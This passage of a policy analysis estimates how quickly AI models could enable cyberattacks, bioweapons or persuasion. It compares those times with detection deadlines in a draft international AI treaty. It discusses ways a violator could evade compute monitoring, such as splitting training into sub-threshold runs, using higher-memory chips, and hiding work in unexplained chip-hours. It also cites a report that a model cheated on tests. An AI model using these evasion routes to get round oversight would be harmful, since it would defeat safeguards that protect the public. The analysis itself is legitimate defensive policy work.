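A smaller test, by the Israeli firm A Security, did include open-weight models. The firm ran seven models in its own harness against newly built web applications, each set containing 14 planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, and that no closed model did better than GLM-5.3. Those two scores differ by only one flaw. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, and the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85, although these figures leave out the cost of finding the leads.

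A violator can write a harness and test it with any model long before getting the one they want, so the harness adds no time for a violator who has prepared.

### Cyberattacks

AISI's 32-step simulated attack, "The Last Ones", provides the longest public record of how models handle a whole attack. The model starts with access to one part of a company network of about 20 computers and has to take over the rest. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results from April 2026, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds those from May.

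| Model | Results published | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |

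With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be chance. AISI first reported two successes for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But the newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI's 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones is for a human expert. The best evidence of how long a model takes comes from a harder simulation, Zero Energy, whose results AISI published in December 2026. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The simulation has many of the defences of a well-run company network and no attack path planted for the model to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened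 cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

At that pace, an attempt at The Last Ones that used all 100 million tokens allowed would take about 21 hours. At K3's success rate, an attacker would need ten attempts on average. Run one after another, they would take nearly nine days and cost about $15,000 at Spheron's price for 32 H100s. Running several at once would take less time. K3 may well be slower on rented chips than GPT-6.2 Astra is on OpenAI's, so these estimates are only good enough to distinguish days from months.

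Both simulations leave out much of what slows a real attacker. On The Last Ones, the model starts inside the network, but a real attacker has to get in first. One difficult way to do that is to exploit a browser flaw, and K3 would not have been much help with it. When UK AISI and CAISI ran K3 on ExploitBench, the test of Chrome flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, whereas the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An attacker using K3 would probably need a simpler way in, such as a stolen password.

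Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no staff watching for intruders. AISI had switched off one important Windows defence for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI thinks that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve on the result. Nobody has published how long a model takes to attack a network that people are actively defending.

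The Zero Energy results come from closed models with their safeguards disabled. They show what a state with its own laboratory, or someone who stole the model weights, could do now. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027.

Open-weight models can already carry out some complete attacks in tests. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers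 say*.

Irregular also found that in about 80 per cent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined, the model had drawn on open-source code memorised in training. Some tests of flaw-finding may therefore overstate how well it would do on private software. GLM-5.3 did find most of the flaws in A Security's applications, which were new, but those flaws had been planted for models to find.

Real attacks provide some evidence too. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malicious software. The groups may have had other reasons to attack more often, but the increase is consistent with the low cost of each attempt in the simulations, which favours attackers who make many attempts.

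### Biological weapons

A model can attack a computer network by itself, but a person has to do laboratory work. The main question is how much a model helps someone who has never done it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, their tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff gave them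 goals but no instructions.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing), 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The models were much less useful for choosing the right genetic material, because they often gave wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

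The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that language models multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate, even the top of that range would mean that under 16 per cent of novices with a language model finished within eight weeks.

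Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants did not have to buy restricted supplies or set up a laboratory unnoticed. The researchers also simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one continuous project. The trial did not cover anything after making a virus, such as producing it in quantity or releasing it.

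Other features of the study suggest that a real attacker might do better than its participants. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences. Participants could not study at home, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to check. A determined attacker would presumably try harder. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

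The participants were also all novices. A state programme, or a group that recruits a trained virologist, already has the skills most of them lacked. A model might help such a team with design or solving problems, but no public trial has measured how much time that saves. The laboratory work would still take weeks because cells need time to grow.

### Mass persuasion and automated AI research

Researchers can measure persuasion fairly directly. They ask participants for their opinion on a political question, have some of them talk to a model, and then ask again. Hong and colleagues cite randomised trials of political persuasion among the experiments that have taught researchers most about the effects of language models. These trials show how much one conversation changes participants' opinions, but not how many people would talk to the model outside an experiment or whether rival campaigns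 would cancel out the effect.

The main bottleneck is therefore an audience. A government that controls a popular app or a broadcaster already has one, while a small group would have to build one with fake accounts or advertising. The timing of the harm may also depend on the election date, since a model ready six months before an election and one ready a week before could both do their damage on polling day. Nobody has measured the time from a working model to a changed election result, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

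Automated AI research could cause harm indirectly, by speeding up the development of more dangerous models. METR, a non-profit that tests models, estimates the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. From METR's results, AISI calculates that the length models can handle with 80 per cent reliability has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. However, these are separate tasks, and research also requires deciding what to try and finding out whether it worked.

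Experiments also take time on chips. The experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* would occupy 1,000 chips for about 17 days, however fast a model can write the code. They would produce another model, which someone must then put to harmful use. Of the threats discussed here that need large numbers of chips, this one has the longest path to harm.

### Whether to count these steps at all

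To be cautious, the IAEA stops counting conversion time when the metal components are ready. An AI inspectorate could do the same and treat a dangerous model as if it had already caused harm.

Little is known about how long the steps between a working model and harm take. No one has measured them for defended networks or for trained biologists, and existing measurements go out of date quickly. On Zero Energy, the median fell from 42.6 to 15.4 hours between two versions of the same model. A violator can also rent the chips, write the harness and choose the target while the model is still in training, and an inspector can't reliably tell whether that has happened. If the inspectorate allows three weeks for preparation that the violator has already done, its deadline is three weeks too late.

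Leaving out the steps after conversion matters much less for nuclear inspectors, because conversion alone takes a week or more, even for metal, which still gives them a usable estimate. For AI weights already in circulation, removing safeguards takes less than a day, so the steps between a working model and harm take up nearly all the time. Without those steps, a cyberattack and a biological weapon would both get an estimate of under a day, although the weapon may take months longer. Someone who designed a detection system around that estimate might give up on detecting biological threats in time, or spend as much effort on detecting them quickly as on detecting cyberattacks quickly.

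A reasonable compromise is to count only the steps that cannot start until the violator has the model, and to use the shortest credible time for each. This follows the IAEA in assuming a well-prepared opponent. The steps that still count are the attack itself for cyberattacks and, for biological weapons, the laboratory work of people who depend on the model's help. A state with its own virologists can do much of that work beforehand, so a designer should not rely on those weeks of delay against a state. The inspectorate should also keep the time to harm separate from the conversion time, so that it can revise one when new tests appear without changing the other.

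The table follows this rule where there is anything to measure. Times run from the moment a prepared violator has a working model.

| Threat | Time to harm | Main bottleneck | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic abuse images | Minutes | None | Strong: documented misuse |
| Cyberattack on a weakly defended network | About a day with the best closed models; up to nine days or so with Kimi K3 | Getting into the network | Moderate: repeated government tests, but the times are calculated |
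| Cyberattack on a hardened network | 15–43 hours in simulation; unknown against active defenders | The defenders' security staff | Limited: one simulated network, closed models only |
| Biological weapon made by novices | More than eight weeks for nearly all of them, probably many months | Laboratory skill and materials | Limited: one small trial with mid-2025 models |
| Biological weapon made by trained specialists | Unknown; probably weeks at least, less if they start before they have the model | Materials and production | Very weak: no public trial |
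| Mass persuasion | Unknown; may depend on the date of an election | An audience | Moderate for single conversations; none for whole populations |
| Automated AI research | Unknown; probably weeks to months before a better model exists, and longer before harm | Chips for experiments | Moderate for separate software tasks; weak for whole research programmes |

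## Compare the total with the deadline for detecting diverted compute

Detecting diverted compute can prevent harm only if detection time plus response time is shorter than conversion time plus time to harm. The longest acceptable detection time is therefore conversion time plus time to harm, minus response time. Suppose a violator needs 30 days to train a model and one day to attack with it, and governments need 14 days after detection to stop the work. Inspectors then have 17 days to discover the training. If training takes only half a day, the result is negative, and governments would be too late even if inspectors noticed at once.

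If the only problem is that the detection deadline is too long, a designer can fix it by requiring more frequent inspections or a faster response. Neither helps if the work fits on chips that no agreement covers, because the violator then diverts nothing for inspectors to discover, even when the harm is months away. A designer therefore has to check whether there is any diversion to detect, as well as whether there is enough time.

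### The limits in a draft agreement

No international agreement that limits training compute or model weights is in force. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it does not provide for inspectors to count chips. The total therefore has to be compared with a deadline from a draft agreement.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto.

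| What the draft covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²² FLOP | Developers report it in advance and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | States declare them and keep them in monitored facilities |
| Registers of those chips | States update them at least every 90 days |

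Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so the 10²³ limit would apply to further training of all open-weight models now in circulation. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need more study. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, gives the same numbers and compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

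The 90 days apply to the list of chips. If a state moved chips out of a declared building just after an update, its next update would not be due for three months. Inspectors might notice sooner, because the draft provides for continuous checks on how declared chips are used, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared jobs. For a declared data centre, the detection time could be days or less. For a hidden one, it depends on intelligence agencies, sales records and whistleblowers.

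The draft also sets deadlines for part of the response. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's governing council then orders a short-notice inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Those steps take up to six days, not counting the council's deliberations, the inspection and any action to stop the work. Fourteen days for the whole response is plausible, but it is an assumption.

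The response could take much longer if the United States or China diverted the compute. The council initially consists of these two countries and can order a short-notice inspection only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The response could be much faster at a declared site, because the treaty's technical body could order a pause in any training run it was already monitoring.

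### How long training takes on sixteen chips

Sixteen H100s are the most that anyone could keep outside the monitoring system. A common estimate of the compute needed for training is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A model needs two operations per active parameter to process a token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. If someone trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

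Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. Real training might reach 40 per cent of that, so the job would take about 11 minutes.

| Training job | Time at 40 per cent of top speed | Time at full 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model, 10 million tokens | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |
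| 10²² FLOP (reporting threshold) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (limit on post-training) | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit on all training) | 5 years | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues say that reaching the reporting threshold would take "around one week", which matches the last column, but their assumptions differ. They assume that training uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and runs at half the chip's top speed. They call this realistic but optimistic. A cautious designer should use the shorter times, since a violator would have good reason to train efficiently.

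The formula leaves out failed runs, data preparation and time lost moving information between chips. It also understates the compute RL needs, because the model first has to generate the attempts it learns from. In a run like Xiaomi's, with about 25,000 attempts of about 100,000 tokens each before every adjustment of the weights, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per adjustment. Five adjustments would exceed the draft's reporting threshold, and about fifty would exceed the limit on post-training.

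The formula also doesn't account for whether a model fits on the chips. Sixteen H100s have too little memory for K3's weights. But the draft measures clusters by speed, and Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 while having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Sixteen H200s would stay within the limit and could hold K3's weights with about 700 gigabytes to spare. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters in training but consider speed more important. That is reasonable for large training runs, but memory is often the tighter constraint when running a finished model or modifying it slightly. An agreement meant to control those activities would need to count memory as well.

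### The test applied to four cases

The table below assumes a 14-day response and the shortest time to harm for a serious threat, about a day for a cyberattack on a weakly defended network. The two RL rows use the run lengths of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

| Case | Chips used | Conversion time | Longest detection time that still prevents a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a new frontier model (10²⁶ FLOP) | 100,000 | 29 days | 16 days |
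| The same model on a smaller cluster | 10,000 | 10 months | 9 months |
| Large RL run on existing weights (870,000 chip-hours) | 3,000 | 12 days | None |
| Shorter RL run on existing weights (100,000 chip-hours) | 100 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Small fine-tuning of a published 70-billion-parameter model | 16 | 11 minutes | None |
| Use of stolen weights | 16–32 | None to half a day | None |

### Pre-training a new frontier model

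A detection deadline works best against someone who has to train a model from scratch, because training takes so many chips that they are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size, heat and power supply. A group of 1,000 chips is harder to find, but a 10²⁶-FLOP training run on it would take eight years.

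The 90-day register is fast enough for a cluster of 10,000 chips, which would need ten months, but too slow for one of 100,000 chips, where inspectors have only 16 days. Everyone would know where such a large data centre was, though, and inspectors would already be inside it.

The treaty's limit is much lower than 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ in three days. That would break the agreement without necessarily producing a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the level where they expected danger, partly to allow for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. They would therefore also restrict research on training methods. Without that restriction, pre-training would slowly become as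 hard to detect as post-training is now.

### Large RL runs on existing weights

Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open-weight. They concede that nobody can stop people from using those models, but think governments can prevent large modifications to them. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is meant to prevent such modifications.

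That limit is sensible. Scher and colleagues put the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The RL run used 3.75 per cent as much, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is just over the limit. Xiaomi's run and OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous would both be well over it if they reached 40 per cent of their chips' top speed.

A violator can use fewer chips, which makes the run slower but easier to hide. The draft comes with a plan for finding existing clusters after the agreement takes effect, starting with the largest.

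| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned date for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 29 days | 10 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | Year 2 |

In every row, inspectors would register the cluster before it could finish a 10²⁴-FLOP run, so the plan is fast enough to enforce the limit on new models. But the cluster could have finished a 10²³-FLOP run by then, so the plan is too slow to enforce the limit on modifying old ones. At the faster training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, inspectors would register the cluster only just before it could finish a 10²⁴-FLOP run. The plan also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster.

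After the first search, the 90-day updates have the same weakness. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could complete a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's in six weeks, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would have four weeks to prevent a cyberattack. If novices needed eight weeks to make a biological weapon with the model's help, inspectors would have about twelve weeks, still slightly less than the 90 days between registers.

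A shorter deadline would therefore help most with large RL, and a faster response would help too. On 3,000 declared chips, a run the size of Xiaomi's would take 12 days, so a 14-day response would come too late. If resident inspectors could stop the run within a day of noticing it, they would have 12 days to notice it.

Some of the proposed technical checks would also need redesigning for this purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limits on the connections between chips as especially promising. Inspectors might, for example, allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The chips could then answer users' questions but could not efficiently work together on one large training run. However, a single group of 128 H100s could still reach 10²³ FLOP in about 23 days. The limit works against pre-training, but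 the groups would have to be much smaller to stop large RL runs.

### Small fine-tuning of a published model

The deadline fails against small fine-tuning for two reasons. A total of 11 minutes plus a day leaves no time for governments to organise a response. The violator also diverts no chips, because the draft permits training below 10²² FLOP without approval, even in a monitored data centre. The 11-minute job uses about 1/2,400 of that amount. Removing the refusals from the largest open-weight models would take an estimated 30 to 300 chip-hours, still less than a twentieth of the threshold.

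Slow threats leave enough time for detection, but they involve no diverted compute to detect. If a group of novices fine-tuned a model and then spent eight weeks or more in a laboratory, a 14-day response would leave at least six weeks for discovery. But inspectors who watch chips would see nothing unusual in that time, so any warning would have to come from the group's other activities.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this problem. It would have to fall to around 10¹⁸ FLOP to cover the 11-minute job, and a single H100 reaches that in 42 minutes. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so an ordinary computer could reach it in two to seven hours. Enforcing such a threshold would therefore require inspectors to monitor gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do that and think it would be wrong to try.

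They also say that training limits are enough only while existing models are fairly safe to use. If a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control its use too, which would require more intrusive measures than the draft contains. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much by themselves. Models have improved since then, and the best closed ones can now take over a hardened simulated network without help. Breaking into a company network is not a catastrophe on the scale they have in mind, so existing models may still be safe enough for training limits to work. But an agreement meant to prevent serious cyberattacks could not rely on training limits alone.

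### Use of stolen weights

How much a compute deadline helps against a thief depends on what the thief steals. Someone who steals a finished model with a dangerous capability may need no training, or half a day to remove its refusals. Running one of the largest models on H100s would exceed the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters, but using H200s would avoid that, and inspectors would struggle to find 32 chips anyway. The theft is the violation that matters, and inspectors cannot detect it by counting chips.

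A thief might instead take a model that has completed pre-training but little RL. This would save the largest part of the cost, but the thief would still have to complete a large RL run, so the deadlines for such runs would apply. The same is true of a state that takes unfinished weights from its own laboratory. Inspectors should therefore shorten their deadlines when they learn of a theft. If they had assumed that a state needed ten months to pre-train a model, they may now have only weeks.

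### What verification of large-scale activity leaves out

Most work on verification concerns much larger activities than these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only large-scale uses, defined as thousands of AI chips over several months. Even 2,000 chips for two months would provide about 2.9 million chip-hours, more than three times the estimate for Xiaomi's RL run, which assumes a price of $3 per chip-hour. None of the post-training runs with figures in this comparison would count as large-scale by that definition.

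There are good reasons for drawing the line there. Checks on small activities would intrude on universities, small companies and eventually private homes. They would also have to be much more precise, because inspectors often work by sampling and approximation and may be unable to tell a small violation from measurement error. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also acknowledges a drawback, which is that a frontier model might be dangerous even when used on a small scale.

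*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which a data centre accounts for what its chips have done, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. At 40 per cent of top speed, a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or a third of the total. A run of 10²³ FLOP, the limit for post-training, takes about 70,000, or 0.03 per cent. Inspectors who could explain 99 per cent of the chip-hours would be certain to notice the frontier run, but the remaining 1 per cent could hide thirty runs at the post-training limit.

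Only some of the proposed methods could become precise enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that security features built into chips, or devices that read the traffic between them, might reveal even small uses of a frontier model, because they record what the chips process. Power meters probably could not, because a small job would fall within their margin of error. Whistleblowers and interviews are also less reliable for small projects, which involve few people. The first two methods still need a lot of development, and they work only on chips that have the features or devices, so they could narrow the gap inside declared data centres but would not detect sixteen chips in an office.

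### Whether published weights make deadlines irrelevant

If someone can modify a published model in minutes, there is no point in trying to detect the diverted compute used for a single small modification aimed at a single target. The case for detection is stronger when the violator has to experiment first or wants to use the model on a large scale.

Experiments multiply the compute a project needs. Twenty attempts at a small RL run of 288 chip-hours would take 5,760 chip-hours, or 15 days on sixteen chips, so monitoring would not stop them. Ten attempts at a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would take a million chip-hours, or seven years on sixteen chips. A violator who needed that much practice would need a large cluster, and inspectors would have more time to find it than the length of the final run suggests. They should not rely on the extra time, though, because a state may already have practised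 on permitted tasks.

Using a modified model at scale can take more chips than modifying it did. A full-length attempt at a simulated network attack takes Kimi K3 about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so ten attempts on each of 1,000 networks would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100-equivalents would need about a year to do this, even at 40 per cent of top speed. Finishing in a week would take more than 800 chips, and probably several times as many, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than in training. A campaign that fast would need either a covered cluster or dozens of separate small ones.

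Some kinds of mass use need less compute. A 5,000-token conversation with each of ten million people would take a model like K3 about 10²² FLOP. Sixteen chips would need around 19 days at 40 per cent of top speed, or two and a half months at 10 per cent. A persuasion campaign could therefore reach a whole country's voters using a cluster below the draft's limit, if it had some way to get their attention.

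Finding the chips would not be enough either, because the draft allows declared data centres to run existing models. Scher and colleagues say a dangerous use of an existing model is much harder to recognise than the training of a new one. An inspector might record that 800 chips were answering requests and never learn that the requests came from someone attacking hospitals. A deadline for detecting large-scale misuse is useful only if inspectors, or the company that owns the chips, can also check what the model is doing.

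### Whether successive small runs should count together

The draft sets its limits for each training run and has no rule for adding runs together. A developer could therefore get around them by stopping training, saving the weights and starting a new run from the same point. In a year, sixteen H100s at 40 per cent of top speed could complete about twenty runs of just under 10²² FLOP on one model. Together they would use twice the compute allowed for post-training, but no single run would reach the reporting threshold.

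Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The IAEA plans for both abrupt diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material and protracted diversion, in which a state removes a little at a time. It can detect protracted diversion because the missing amounts add up in the accounts.

Verifiers need to add up diverted compute even if they lower the threshold for each check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers a violator who combines unaccounted-for compute in declared data centres with compute in hidden ones. It suggests setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit, so that two violations too small to detect cannot together exceed the limit. This works when there are only two places to hide compute, but a developer who can divide training into any number of runs would respond to a halved threshold by doing twice as many.

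An agreement should therefore count all the training that one developer, or several working together, does on a model and its descendants. It need not count training that the developer discards, because that training adds nothing directly to the final weights. Inspectors would need records of runs below 10²² FLOP to keep this total, and the draft does not require such records. Declared data centres could log these runs automatically.

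The rule would be hard to apply to open-weight models, which thousands of people modify and share. Someone who downloads a modified version may not know how much training it has had, and it would be unfair to blame a student whose run happened to pass the limit. Starting each independent developer's count at zero would avoid this, but a violator could then pass a model between front companies to reset the count. A developer could also use distillation to move a model's abilities into new weights with no recorded history. Adding up runs would close the gap for declared data centres and large companies. On unmonitored chips, it would give prosecutors a clearer offence but would not help anyone detect it.

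### Setting limits to leave enough time

Negotiators could decide how much time they need and set limits that provide it, instead of deriving a deadline from the conversion time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this by restricting Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that the country would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. Negotiators called this period the breakout time.

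A proposal from September 2026 would apply the idea to a pause in AI development by capping the capability of permitted models. The cap would be set so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from a permitted model to a dangerous one, meaning one that can improve itself without human help or help people carry out biological attacks. The aim is to be confident of at least one year in practice. The extra time is a margin for error, since progress in AI is hard to predict, partly because better models speed up work on their successors.

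A stricter limit on chips could partly make up for a looser limit on capability, and vice versa. Allowing a stronger model might leave the breakout time unchanged if each organisation could hold only half as many chips. If someone published a better training method, the authority in charge could tighten either limit, though tightening the capability limit might mean deleting the strongest permitted models.

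The proposal addresses a real weakness in fixed compute limits. As stocks of chips grow, a cheat needs less time, as in Gan's model of a pause. An agreement based on breakout time would have to respond to that growth. Scher and colleagues also worry that existing chips make breakout too fast, and their draft would let the council limit annual chip production. They estimate that destroying the chips and the factories could extend breakout to a decade or more, but they chose to keep both to preserve AI's benefits.

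The main practical objection is that nobody can measure a breakout time of two or three years. Analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time from the number and speed of its centrifuges. For AI, inspectors would have to predict how fast a secret team could make discoveries with help from models that are also improving. They could test small parts of the estimate, as OpenAI did when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, but not the whole estimate.

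Published weights also limit what a cap can achieve. If everyone has a copy of a capable model, a violator can start from it no matter how low governments set the cap for new models. For cyberattacks on weakly defended networks, that starting point already leaves at most days to detect diverted compute. A cap could still preserve time for threats that published models can't yet support, such as fully automated AI research, if governments set it before someone publishes a model that can.

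## Choose controls for threats that detection cannot catch in time

Nuclear inspectors also have too little time to detect the diversion of some materials. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) thought the IAEA was about right to estimate that plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal could be turned into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. He estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was puzzled that the agency still allowed itself a month to detect a diversion, since a state could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the deadline.

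A one-week detection goal would not have solved the problem, because diplomacy takes longer than shaping metal into bomb parts. After a discovery, IAEA staff must report to the agency's board, which must then report to the UN Security Council. Cochran argued that even a month was too short for this, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. He concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not have a bomb's worth of plutonium or high-enriched uranium, either as metal or in unirradiated compounds. He also wanted to bar them from running plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

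### How governments handle material that is nearly ready to use

Governments did not adopt Cochran's ban. Japan, for example, has no nuclear weapons but holds tonnes of separated plutonium. Countries with such material guard it and try to watch it continuously. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, explain that accounting can reveal a loss only after it has happened, while physical protection can stop one in progress. National authorities provide that protection with fences, badges, motion sensors, exit checks and armed guards. The IAEA adds seals and cameras, and some plants use instruments to estimate their stocks far more often than the usual once a year.

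Continuous monitoring has not worked as well as its designers hoped. Kuperman and colleagues cite a 2009 calculation by Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project for Japan's large Rokkasho plant. She found that a 1 per cent measurement error there would amount to 80 kilograms of plutonium a year, or ten significant quantities. At THORP, a British plant, a leak of liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium went unnoticed for some eight months, although the operator had described its accounting as near real time. Nobody had stolen the plutonium, but the goal was to detect a loss of such material within one month. Kuperman and colleagues recommend postponing new plants of this kind until inspectors can meet their goals.

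The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reduced the starting material for a bomb. In 2013 Iran had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, a level that takes about 90 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. It could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Under an interim agreement, Iran diluted or converted that stock. The 2015 deal then capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, the stock at 300 kilograms of gas, and the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at 5,060. Together, these limits raised the time needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb to about 12 months.

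The deal added months to the work a violator would have to do, and it also shortened detection and response. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* describes inspections to detect cheating promptly and a mechanism to punish it. But the extra months lasted only as long as the deal's limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By February 2023, a US defence official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days, The Express Tribune (2023) reported.

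Some AI controls can likewise lengthen the conversion time or the time to harm, and others can shorten the detection time or the response time. Guarding weights and not publishing them work a little differently, because they deny a violator the trained model that makes conversion so fast.

### Guarding weights that nobody has published

Conversion time excludes the time needed to obtain weights, so better security does not slow down a thief who already has a copy. But a thief who fails to steal the weights has to start from a weaker published model or pre-train a new one on a large cluster. If security prevents the theft, inspectors therefore face a threat they might catch instead of one they cannot.

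Weight security is usually measured against five levels from RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose team interviewed 32 experts in security and AI. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Not specified |
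| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

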